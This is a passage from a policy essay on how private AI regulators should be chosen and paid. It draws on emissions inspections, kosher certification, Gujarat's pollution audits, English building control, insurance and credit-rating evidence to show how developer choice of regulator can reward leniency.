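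Another comparison was between older and newer cars, because one trick for passing the test worked better on older ones. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had time to look for faults. A car built between 1996 and 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset, while a newer car could pass with only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points among the older cars and had almost no effect among the newer ones.

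This is the most useful result for a designer, because it suggests that competition lowers standards mainly where inspectors have discretion in applying them. The newer cars went to the same stations, which faced the same rivals and had the same motive to please customers, but a small change in the test rules removed most of the opportunity to be lenient.

Competition increased leniency most at new stations. With no rival nearby, stations in their first year were slightly stricter than established ones, but each additional rival raised the pass rate at new stations by 0.22 points more than at established ones. About 40% of new stations closed within a year, and because prices were fixed, they could not attract customers with an introductory discount. In a new AI scheme, every private regulator would be a newcomer looking for its first clients. Newcomers can also compete by being stricter,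 as a credit-rating agency did when it entered a market with higher standards than the incumbent's, but they need clients who benefit from a strict verdict.

Stations with at least one close rival were also less likely to be among the strictest tenth in the state (9.1%, against 10.9% of stations without one). Bennett and colleagues calculate that close rivals accounted for at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. This probably understates the effect of customer choice, because a station with no rival within two blocks may still have one a mile away. They also caution that the results do not definitively prove cause and effect, since stations choose where to open.

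In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its stations, with at least one at every station, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But these penalties fell on the stations. A driver who had sought out an easy test had little to lose if the state later caught the tester, so *R* was close to zero for the client. An AI developer whose regulator lost its licence would have to find another regulator and explain itself to customers, so it should choose more carefully than a car owner.

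Unlike New York's stations, private AI regulators could also compete on fees. Bennett and colleagues warn that a low fixed price can leave firms with only illegitimate ways to compete. A government that capped regulators' fees to help small developers might therefore accidentally encourage leniency.

### Kosher agencies compete on reliability

Kosher certification in the United States moved in the opposite direction. Observant Jews often cannot tell by looking at a product whether its maker followed Jewish dietary rules. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton 2014) describes a market that began with widespread fraud. In 1925 New York City's Department of Markets estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not. In the late 1930s the city and state together had 16 full-time kosher inspectors for 18,000 establishments.

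Packaged food cost less to certify as kosher than meat did. Kosher meat requires a specially trained slaughterer and supervision until sale, so an honest butcher has high costs and a dishonest one can make a large profit by substituting ordinary meat. A cake-mix factory needs one initial inspection and then visits that range from weekly to annual. *C* was small for these manufacturers because they could spread that expense over tens of thousands of packages.

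Food companies also had something to gain from kosher certification. Rabbi Alexander Rosenberg, who took over the certification service of the Orthodox Union (OU), a Jewish communal organization, in 1950, told them that kosher buyers were concentrated in the big cities, where higher sales would earn a product better shelf space and bring it to other shoppers' attention. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines recalled that sales of its cake mix to ordinary consumers rose 40% in the two months after OU certification. Menachem Lubinsky, a market analyst, attributes between 2% and 20% of a typical product's sales to its kosher certificate. Both figures come from people in the food business, and neither is based on a controlled comparison, but they suggest that *V* was well above zero.

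Extra sales explain why a manufacturer would want a kosher mark, but not why it would want one from a strict agency. To explain that, Lytton looks first at the buyers. More than 12 million Americans buy kosher food because it is kosher, but only 8% of them are religious Jews. The rest buy it for reasons such as health, taste or lactose intolerance. The religious Jews monitor the agencies. They call an agency's hotline when a product marked as dairy-free lists milk as an ingredient, and they pass on warnings through congregations and websites. The other 92% benefit from this monitoring without doing any of it, as Winter thought most shareholders did.

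Buyers' attention would have achieved little if all approvals had looked alike. Packaged food certified by individual rabbis often carried a plain letter K, which did not identify the certifier. The OU used its own symbol, so buyers could reward or punish the OU itself, and a manufacturer that hired it was paying for its reputation.

Agencies also depend on one another's work. An ice cream maker may buy vanilla extract from a factory that another agency certifies. If the extract isn't kosher, neither is the ice cream, so the ice cream maker's agency examines how the other agency works and can reject its certificate. A vanilla producer that picks a lenient agency may therefore lose business customers who have no interest in religious law. Most agencies certify some ingredients and some finished products, so they regularly check their competitors.

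More than 300 kosher agencies compete, but the five largest hold over 80% of the market. Lytton thinks this concentration helps, because a few large agencies can agree on common standards and warn one another about a bad certifier. Religious belief also helps, since many of the staff regard it as a grave sin to cause another Jew to eat forbidden food. A licensing authority can copy the agencies' distinctive marks but not this religious motive.

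The evidence that certification became reliable is decent but incomplete. By its own count, the OU certifies about half a million products a year, investigates around 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol, and takes action in about 50 of them. Between 2005 and 2010, New York State inspectors made more than 3,700 visits to nearly 900 food factories, found four violations of the state's kosher fraud law, and issued 16 warnings. Lytton accepts that this evidence is not conclusive, because rabbis disagree about what the rules require and there is no neutral benchmark.

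Lytton also set out to explain success, so the kosher case does not show how often private certification succeeds. In the same article, Lytton notes that a private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Shoppers surely cared about salmonella, but they had little chance to choose peanut products based on the quality of the auditor.

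Even in kosher food, competition did not push every agency toward the strictest standard. Some agencies are deliberately more lenient than the leading ones and others are stricter, because they serve different groups of buyers. A bad kosher certificate also harms the people who buy the food, whereas an AI model may injure people who did not buy it.

### A common AI certificate would not reward rigor

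Fathom predicts that IVOs will cause a race to the top in AI. Under the plan in Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a developer that passes voluntary certification earns a "gold standard" seal. Customers then trust its products more, so IVOs "turn safety standards into a competitive advantage".

This explains why a developer would want a seal, but not why it would choose a strict IVO over a lenient one. Suppose every IVO awards the same seal, and the seal brings any certified developer $50 million in extra profit. The developer earns that $50 million whichever IVO it picks, so *V*, the difference in value between the two certificates, is zero. Likewise, if a state protects every certified developer from lawsuits, that adds nothing to *I*. A valuable common seal therefore gives developers a strong reason to get certified by the quickest and cheapest route.

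The plain letter K had the same weakness. A seal could reward rigor if it named the IVO and buyers knew how the IVOs compared. The threat of losing a licence only holds IVOs to a minimum standard, so it can't replace that reward.

Fathom also wants each state to run its own process and recognize the other states' outcomes, which would save developers the expense of repeated testing. But kosher agencies keep one another honest partly because each can refuse another's certificate, and automatic recognition would remove that power. A developer could then look for the most lenient IVO in any participating state and use its result in all of them.

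AI products have supply chains like the one for ice cream. A company that builds hospital software on another developer's model inherits the model's faults. If a private regulator had to answer for the finished software, it would have reason to examine how the model's regulator had tested the model. But there are only a handful of leading models to build on, so refusing one would be a drastic step.

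### Business buyers want assurance but struggle to judge it

Buyers also need to recognize good testing, and Fathom's own interviews suggest that most cannot. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, says clients "can't really tell who's legitimate and who can actually do the work". Companies that use AI told Fathom they need independent assurance but have no reliable way to find it or judge its quality. Large companies looking for an evaluator tend to call one of a few well-known firms, which gives those firms some reason to protect their reputations but may not make them strict.

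Part of the problem is that evaluators measure different things. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that in every engagement she helps the client define what "good" means. Such tailoring can produce a better test for a particular product, but Brown points out that it makes results hard to compare across firms. It also leaves evaluators with far more discretion than New York's car inspectors had, and competition in New York did its damage where inspectors had the most discretion. Brown would start with accreditation, in which an outside body checks that an evaluator is competent. Accreditation would help buyers avoid frauds, but a pass or fail result would not show which of two accredited evaluators is stricter.

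Graded certificates might help customers recognize stricter audits. A paper published with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of leading AI companies, proposes four assurance levels. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, describes the lowest as some outside testing with limited access, much like current practice. The highest would be strong enough to support international agreements. A hospital could require a particular level in its contracts without judging the tests itself. But a level describes how thorough an audit is supposed to be, and a lenient auditor could still do a high-level audit badly.

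Brundage told Kahn that large businesses may demand audits before they buy AI, and that insurers and investors may demand them too. This is a forecast, and his institute advocates such audits and has received money from Fathom and an AI insurance company. It does not show that buyers already pay more for a product because a stricter auditor approved it.

Buyers have reason to care how strict a regulator is, because AI companies leave them with much of the risk. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from CSIS, a Washington think tank, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other leading developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Such a cap has opposite effects on the inequality. It lowers *R*, because the developer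 owes its customers less when something goes wrong, but it should raise *V*, because a customer that bears the loss ought to value better testing. However, CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few leading models to buy. These customers can hardly insist on a stricter regulator.

### Insurers could reward rigor once they can measure it

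Insurers did make strict certification profitable in fire safety, the other success that Lytton describes. In 1895 an association of American fire insurers funded William Henry Merrill, an engineer, to test building materials and electrical appliances. His operation became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers required UL-approved materials as a condition of coverage, so a manufacturer without the UL label could lose sales. They also investigated fires to see whether a certified product was at fault or a standard was too low. They were as attentive as observant kosher buyers because they stood to lose money on claims. UL charged manufacturers the same fee whether a product passed or failed.

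Insurers have so far responded to AI mostly by withdrawing coverage. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and CSIS cites a report in The Information that state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests. The exclusion that W.R. Berkley proposed would cover claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS attributes the withdrawal mainly to insurers' inability to see which models their clients run, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. An insurer that refuses to cover AI cannot offer a discount for a strict regulator's certificate.

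A survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, seems to point the other way, but it gives no estimate of *V* because it covered willingness to pay more for insurance, not for AI that an independent body had tested. Of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for policies that explicitly cover generative AI.

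A small specialist market comes closer to what Fathom has in mind. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC's certificate. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, certification tests a system with more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Other insurers have also started to link coverage to evidence. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a client governs its AI, and Munich Re sells policies that pay out when a model's performance falls below an agreed level.

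These products suggest that evidence of testing can help a developer get insurance, which a developer whose customers insist on coverage might value more than any discount. They do not yet show that an insurer charges less when a stricter private regulator has done the testing. The market for dedicated AI liability insurance is also tiny, and the trade publication Insurance Thought Leadership calls its total premium "immaterial". The publication adds that a model's measured error rate is a poor basis for a price because it changes with the test, the evaluator and the setting.

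The publication also objects that an evaluator that also insures its clients is not independent. That is true, but an insurer that certifies carelessly has to pay some of the resulting claims, whereas an ordinary auditor may lose nothing unless someone sues it. Combining the two roles could therefore encourage rigor about the harms the policy covers. It could also tempt a young insurer to approve clients too easily, because it collects premiums now and pays claims later.

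Insurers may themselves compete in ways that lower standards. CSIS discusses a 2025 study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and did little to improve clients' security. The insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently, so a company could find cheap coverage without much scrutiny, just as a driver could find an easy emissions test. CSIS blames a lack of shared incident data and of tools to verify clients' security, and recommends that governments license IVOs to provide such verification for AI. Strict IVOs would then depend on being rewarded by insurers, who would in turn rely on them for reliable information. Fire insurers avoided that deadlock by funding UL, which did not become financially independent of them until 1916.

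An AI developer choosing between private regulators today is closest to the row of the table where *V* and *I* are both zero. With the other invented figures unchanged, it would prefer the strict regulator only if it thought there was more than a one in five chance that someone would expose the lenient one. Better measurement could raise *V* and *I* for common failures, such as a customer service agent that gives wrong refunds, because insurers would see enough claims to learn which certificates predict fewer claims. Rare disasters would give them few claims to learn from. AIUC's policies also cover at most $50 million per client, so an insurer in its position has little financial reason to demand tests for a disaster that would cost a thousand times as much.

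## Deciding who picks and pays the regulator

A strict private regulator risks losing clients only if AI developers choose their own regulators. Where buyers and insurers do not yet reward strictness, a government can let someone else choose the regulator. It can also change who pays, which is a separate decision because a developer can pay a regulator it did not choose, and a common fund can pay one that the developer chose.

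| Who picks and pays | How a regulator wins work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks and pays | It appeals to developers through price, speed, expertise or leniency | Lenient regulators take clients from strict ones |
| An authority assigns, and the developer pays | It satisfies the authority | The developer disputes or delays fees to put pressure on the regulator |
| An authority assigns, and a levy on developers funds a common pool | It satisfies the authority | The authority sets the wrong fee or misjudges quality |
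| The developer's insurer picks, and the developer pays through its premium | It helps the insurer avoid claims | Developers choose insurers that ask for little |

A common pool does little if developers still choose their regulators, because its money would then go to the lenient ones. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund run by an independent nonprofit, because many assessors are small and depend on money from the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further by proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign them to developers, with an industry fee paying for the work. The fee would be optional, however, so developers who disliked their assigned auditors could stop paying it, which a compulsory levy would prevent.

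### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to assign auditors comes from environmental audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor visits three times a year and measures pollution in the plant's air and water. On paper, the scheme had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed a false report.

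Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) ran a two-year experiment with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks on a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places,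 usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. Those auditors had reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where a plant is legal without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

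Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported readings as within the limit about 18 percentage points less often at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

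The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

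The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they found it less than 50% over. An AI authority that assigned honest regulators but ignored their reports could expect little change in developers' behavior.

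The experiment does not isolate the effect of random assignment, because the researchers introduced it together with central payment, a higher fee and back-checks. They added a bonus for accuracy a year later, and the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as it began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how reports would have changed without it.

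Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could keep the extra money or kick some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, the auditors would have a motive to seem lenient to their next client, even with back-checks. An assigned auditor would still cut corners if the fee did not cover the cost of an audit. New York's car inspections, where the price is fixed but drivers choose the garage, show that fixing the fee alone is not enough.

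The central fund also consisted of money raised for the study, so the study did not test how plants would react to a levy. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system, including pollution controls, cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warn that two years may be too short to see problems such as collusion between auditors and the people who check them.

Parts of Gujarat's approach would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so a consistent gap between their readings pointed to misreporting. But two honest AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model's advice on making a toxin is dangerous. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so the random assignment of any one plant's auditor had little effect on the overall results. If an authority randomly assigns five leading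 AI developers to three regulators, one unlucky draw could leave a very capable model with the weakest regulator.

### England's retreat from choice in building control

England has let builders choose their inspectors for four decades. Building control means checking plans, visiting sites and certifying that work meets the building regulations. The Building Act 1984 opened this work to private "approved inspectors", while local councils kept the power to enforce the rules. At first the only private inspector was the National House Building Council (NHBC), which also sells warranties on new homes. The industry objected to the monopoly, and from 1997 other private inspectors could register and compete with it.

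The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which advised the government on the system's future, says many builders moved to private inspectors for speed and commercial flexibility. Councils competed with the inspectors for the same clients. In 2012–13 the government removed several requirements for builders to notify the council at key stages of construction, which gave inspectors more discretion over when to visit.

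In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a council-owned tower block in London, killed 72 people. Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed the building regulations for the government, criticized the system in 2018 for letting developers choose their own regulator and called for ending that choice for high-rise housing. In its final report in 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that private inspectors' commercial interest in winning and keeping clients conflicted with their duty to the public, and that competition had created a similar conflict for councils. Many clients, contractors and architects had come to treat building control mainly as a source of advice.

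The council itself handled building control for Grenfell Tower's refurbishment, so the fire is not an example of a private inspector failing. According to the panel, councils also have a conflict of interest when they enforce the rules on building projects they lead. A public office that replaced private regulators would still be under pressure to please clients if it had to compete for them or answered to the body it was inspecting.

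The Building Safety Act 2022 ended builders' choice of who provides building control for "higher-risk" buildings, mainly tall residential blocks, and gave the job to a new public body, the Building Safety Regulator. For other buildings, builders can still choose between nearly 250 council services and about 80 private firms. The government set up the panel in 2025, with Hackitt as chair, to decide whether that choice should continue.

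The Building Control Independent Panel concluded that it should not. The panel heard that competition pushed fees below the cost of proper oversight and that pressure from clients, more than risk, could determine how often inspectors visited. Some extensions and standard houses were inspected only once, at completion, and structural defects went unnoticed. Private firms also had little reason to report a serious breach, because only councils can order work to stop, and a private inspector that wants formal action has to hand the project back to the council and lose the client.

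The panel wants new public bodies to assign each project to an inspector according to competence, capacity and risk. During a transition, builders could state a preference, but the public body would make the final decision. The panel also favors set fees and asks the government to consider a minimum number of inspections for common types of building, so that firms cannot win work by visiting less often.

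The UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report government response* (2026) accepts the panel's overall diagnosis. *Building control reform*, from CIBSE, a professional body for building engineers, says the government accepted most of the recommendations. But *Building Control Independent Panel* (2026), from the private inspection firm Socotec Building Control, describes the response as an initial position, with further analysis to come. For most buildings, developers can still choose who regulates their work.

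Evidence from England supports the prediction of a race to the bottom, but unlike the New York study, it doesn't measure the effect of competition. The panel relied heavily on testimony and complained that data on inspections and enforcement were incomplete. Council budgets also shrank and the rules loosened while private firms were expanding, so competition was not the only reason for weak inspection.

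Changing who chooses the regulator would also not supply missing expertise. The panel estimates that England is about 2,000 inspectors short and expects another 1,500 to retire by 2035. It warns against reforming faster than the system can absorb. If an AI authority assigned work before there were enough competent evaluators, it would mostly be deciding which developers had to wait and which got the weaker teams.

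### Why Congress did not assign credit raters

The United States came close to adopting an assignment system for credit ratings. Bond issuers usually choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and after the 2008 financial crisis many people blamed this arrangement for inflated ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's amendment to create an assignment system for structured finance products, such as bonds backed by pools of mortgages. A new board, with investors in the majority, would have chosen the agency that gave each product its first rating. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have overseen the board.

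Issuers would still have paid for the first rating and could have bought more from agencies they chose. The board could have assigned the first rating by lottery or rotation. It would also have reviewed how accurate each agency's ratings were, so an agency could have gained work by being accurate.

The House had not passed a similar measure. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced the board in the final Dodd-Frank Act with an instruction to the SEC to study the problem and then create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place the following May, but the commission never created the board.

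Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors would mistake an official assignment for an official endorsement. They also doubted that a board could judge which agencies were accurate. The objection about improvement is strong against a pure lottery, but weaker if the system rewards accuracy with pay or more work, as Gujarat's did in its second year. The worry about endorsement matters less for AI, because a government that licenses private regulators has already endorsed them. Accuracy would still be hard to judge, especially for rare disasters.

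The amendment failed more because Congress left the decision to an agency that could postpone it than because anyone proved assignment unworkable. A legislature that wants an AI authority to assign regulators would do better to require assignment in the statute and let the authority choose only the method.

### Requiring insurance instead

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the August 2026 essay from AI Frontiers, objects to IVOs that developers select and pay, because such IVOs have a reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. The insurer would have its own capital at stake, so it would want an accurate assessment, whether it made one itself or hired an evaluator.

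The developer would still choose the insurer, but this need not cause a problem. An insurer that asks few questions ought to charge more for the risks it cannot see, so a reckless developer could avoid scrutiny only by paying higher premiums. The arrangement fails if the insurer charges too little, and an insurer that underprices a once-in-a-century disaster may win customers for decades before it learns of the mistake.

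*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Trout works for the insurance start-up AIUC, but the company did not fund the research. Insurers have audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. They have also underpriced risks to gain market share and encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information.

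An insurer profits by reducing what it pays in claims, which does not always mean reducing harm. For example, a cyber insurer may help a client hire lawyers who keep damaging findings out of court. Trout therefore favors clear and strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal maneuvers and makes prevention a better investment. Mandatory insurance is only as protective as the liability law behind it, because an insurer has no claim to worry about if the victim cannot sue the developer.

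The size of the policy matters just as much. Suppose better testing would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Society's expected losses would fall by $25 million a year. An insurer whose policy paid at most $500 million would save only $250,000 a year in expected claims, so it would not demand a testing program that cost $5 million. The policy would have to cover $10 billion before the savings matched that cost.

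Few insurers could offer such a policy alone. Trout looks at other catastrophic risks, including nuclear accidents and terrorism, and finds that insurers can generally price known dangers even when they lack good data. They struggle with dangers nobody has thought of, although Trout doubts that any other institution does better. Large policies can make an insurer more careful, because it cannot afford to wait for accidents and learn from them.

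CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for the private market. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance and industry funds with a limit on liability for nuclear accidents. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return for agreeing to bear the loss if a defined disaster occurs. Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer and charge developers of the largest models a fee for each training run, based on the run's risk.

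These plans could pay more victims, but they encourage care only if a riskier developer pays more. If taxpayers cover all losses above $1 billion for free, neither the developer nor its private insurer gains from preventing losses above that amount. But a government that charges for the risk has to estimate it, and so needs the expertise that mandatory insurance was supposed to bring in from the market.

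Trout's recommendation would leave little competition. The law would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned. A single insurer could keep the benefits of the safety research it paid for, and developers could not threaten to switch to a more lenient one.

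Mutuals have promoted safety before. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged its members to build in brick. Members of an AI mutual would help pay for one another's accidents, so each would want the others to be careful. But the developers would jointly own their overseer and share an interest in weak rules on harms that exceeded the mutual's coverage or that victims could not trace to a developer.

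NHBC and other English home warranty providers offer a warranty and building control together, so the insurer is also the inspector. This should encourage careful inspection, because the provider pays for later defects. The building control panel accepted that reasoning but also heard a complaint that some providers make their money on the warranty and use cheap building control to attract builders. An AI insurer could likewise offer light testing to win a profitable policy, especially if the policy didn't cover most of the dangers it failed to test for.

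### What would be lost without client choice

Letting companies choose their regulator has practical advantages that an assignment system has to replace. A company that makes medical software may know which regulator understands hospitals, while a lottery may assign it a specialist in self-driving cars. A regulator also has to learn how a client's systems work before it can test them well. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that where this initial learning takes a lot of work, as with a large company's accounts, an assignment may need to last longer than a year.

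Letting developers choose their regulator also gives regulators a reason to work quickly, because a developer can switch if its regulator is slow. If the regulator were assigned, the developer could only complain to the authority.

Competition also holds down fees. An authority that sets fees has to guess what good testing costs, and the regulators it asks have a reason to exaggerate. The researchers in Gujarat could estimate the cost of an audit from a list of laboratory charges. No such list exists for testing a new kind of AI model, and one regulator may need ten times as much staff time as another because its methods are worse.

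Duflo and colleagues cite related work of theirs that found some evidence that, even in Gujarat's corrupt audit market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices. That reward was too weak to keep most reports honest, but it suggests that a few clients will pay for credibility when someone else relies on the result.

The case for letting developers choose their regulator is therefore strongest when the harm would fall on customers who can judge the testing. When it would fall on strangers, a developer's preference is weak evidence of which regulator would protect them best, so less is lost by assigning one. The same developer could choose its regulator for product faults and be assigned one for biological weapons.

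A designer can also keep some of the advantages of choice within an assignment system. The authority could group regulators by specialty, assign only those qualified for the product, and send more work to those whose findings hold up in back-checks. It should be careful about letting developers nominate candidates. If each developer submits a list of three acceptable regulators, a regulator has to be on those lists to get any work, and being lenient is a good way to get on them. Letting a developer object to one assignment, for a stated reason such as the regulator's ties to a competitor, would protect the developer and give regulators less reason to please it than nomination would.

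## Limiting the influence of large clients

A developer can influence its private regulator even if an authority assigned them to each other. The regulator may need the developer's fees to pay its staff and the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Some of its employees may hope to work for the developer later. A regulator that knows what it could lose may soften a report, so this kind of capture can happen without a bribe and often without an explicit threat.

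Suppose a regulator earns $50 million a year and spends $45 million, mostly on salaries. If a client that supplies 5% of its revenue leaves, the regulator's profit falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. If a client that supplies 20% leaves, the regulator loses $5 million a year until it dismisses staff. Only the larger client can put the regulator in danger by leaving, even if both clients have the same contract.

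Individual employees can have their own reasons to be lenient. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to join companies they had rated. It found that these analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not those of other companies. A regulator that doesn't depend on any one client could therefore still produce a biased report if the person writing it wanted a job with the developer.

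### Rating agencies favored their biggest clients

The most detailed evidence on large clients comes from credit rating agencies. They grade borrowers and bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default. Many institutions are allowed to hold only "investment grade" bonds, rated BBB− or better, so a small change in a rating can matter a great deal to the issuer. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share, the agencies began to charge issuers instead.

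Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model what happens next. An agency studies an investment and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it chooses to publish that rating. The agency can propose a good rating for an investment it believes is bad, but its reputation suffers if the investment defaults. In simplified form, inflating the rating pays when

*f* > *d* × *k*,

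where *f* is the income the agency would otherwise lose, *d* is the chance of default, and *k* is the future profit that a default would cost the agency.

In an invented example, a rating agency earns a $500,000 fee for rating a deal with a 10% chance of default, and a default would cost the agency $20 million. Inflating the rating has an expected cost of $2 million, more than the fee, so the agency stays honest. But if the issuer brings ten such deals a year and might take them all elsewhere, the agency risks losing $5 million in fees by refusing to inflate a single rating. Honesty also becomes less profitable in a boom. If the chance of default drops to 2%, the expected cost of inflating the rating is only $400,000, which is less than the fee from even a one-time client.

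Competition can make this worse. An issuer can get proposed ratings from two agencies and publish only the better one. Some investors take that rating at face value and do not consider that another agency may have proposed a lower one. Bolton and colleagues conclude that investors can be better off with one agency than with two, even though two honest ratings would tell them more. An AI developer could likewise mislead its customers by hiring two evaluators and publishing only the more favorable report.

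The market for mortgage-backed securities had clients large enough to make such threats credible. In the SEC's sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan, 2012) found that during the boom of 2004–2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on similar securities from small ones, as if they suspected that the large issuers' ratings were inflated. The large issuers' securities later lost more of their value, so the suspicion seems to have been justified.

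Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, studied 672 deals from 1999 to 2011, most of them European, in which issuers sold bonds backed by pools of loans. They measured the business relationship directly by adding up, for each deal, how much business of this kind the issuer gave each of the three big rating agencies in the six months before and after. Issuers divided their business very differently. Over the whole period, Bank of America gave Standard & Poor's (S&P) 76% more than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same. Efing and Hau could therefore compare how different agencies treated the same issuer, which rules out the issuer's general reputation as an explanation. They also adjusted for overdue loans, guarantees and other signs of risk.

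Efing and Hau compared whole deals by converting their ratings into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for bonds with those ratings. When an agency did about four times as much business with an issuer, its ratings implied 41% less extra interest, a reduction of about 0.04 percentage points relative to an average of 0.10. That would save the issuer roughly $470,000 a year on the median deal, which was worth $1.18 billion.

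Rating agencies did larger favors for big issuers on complicated deals, where outsiders would have found them harder to detect, and during the boom. It is not certain that the issuers' business caused the leniency, because issuers may also have given more business to agencies that were already lenient. This uncertainty matters less than it might seem for designing a regulatory system, since generous ratings and a client's money went together in both cases.

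A 2004 S&P memorandum said that, when discussing rating criteria, staff should consult "Client Value Managers", who were responsible for the commercial relationship with clients. The US Justice Department later quoted the memorandum in a lawsuit. Dependence on revenue can also affect ratings across a whole line of business. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Structured products, the agency's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, defaulted far more often than other bonds with the same ratings.

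### A third agency may have lowered standards for corporate bonds

If losing one client is so dangerous, more competition between regulators could make matters worse, because the client has more places to go. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this on corporate bond ratings, a market S&P and Moody's had long dominated. Fitch grew quickly after a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew more in some industries than in others, which made it possible to compare them. Between the first and second halves of the 1995–2006 sample, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in transport.

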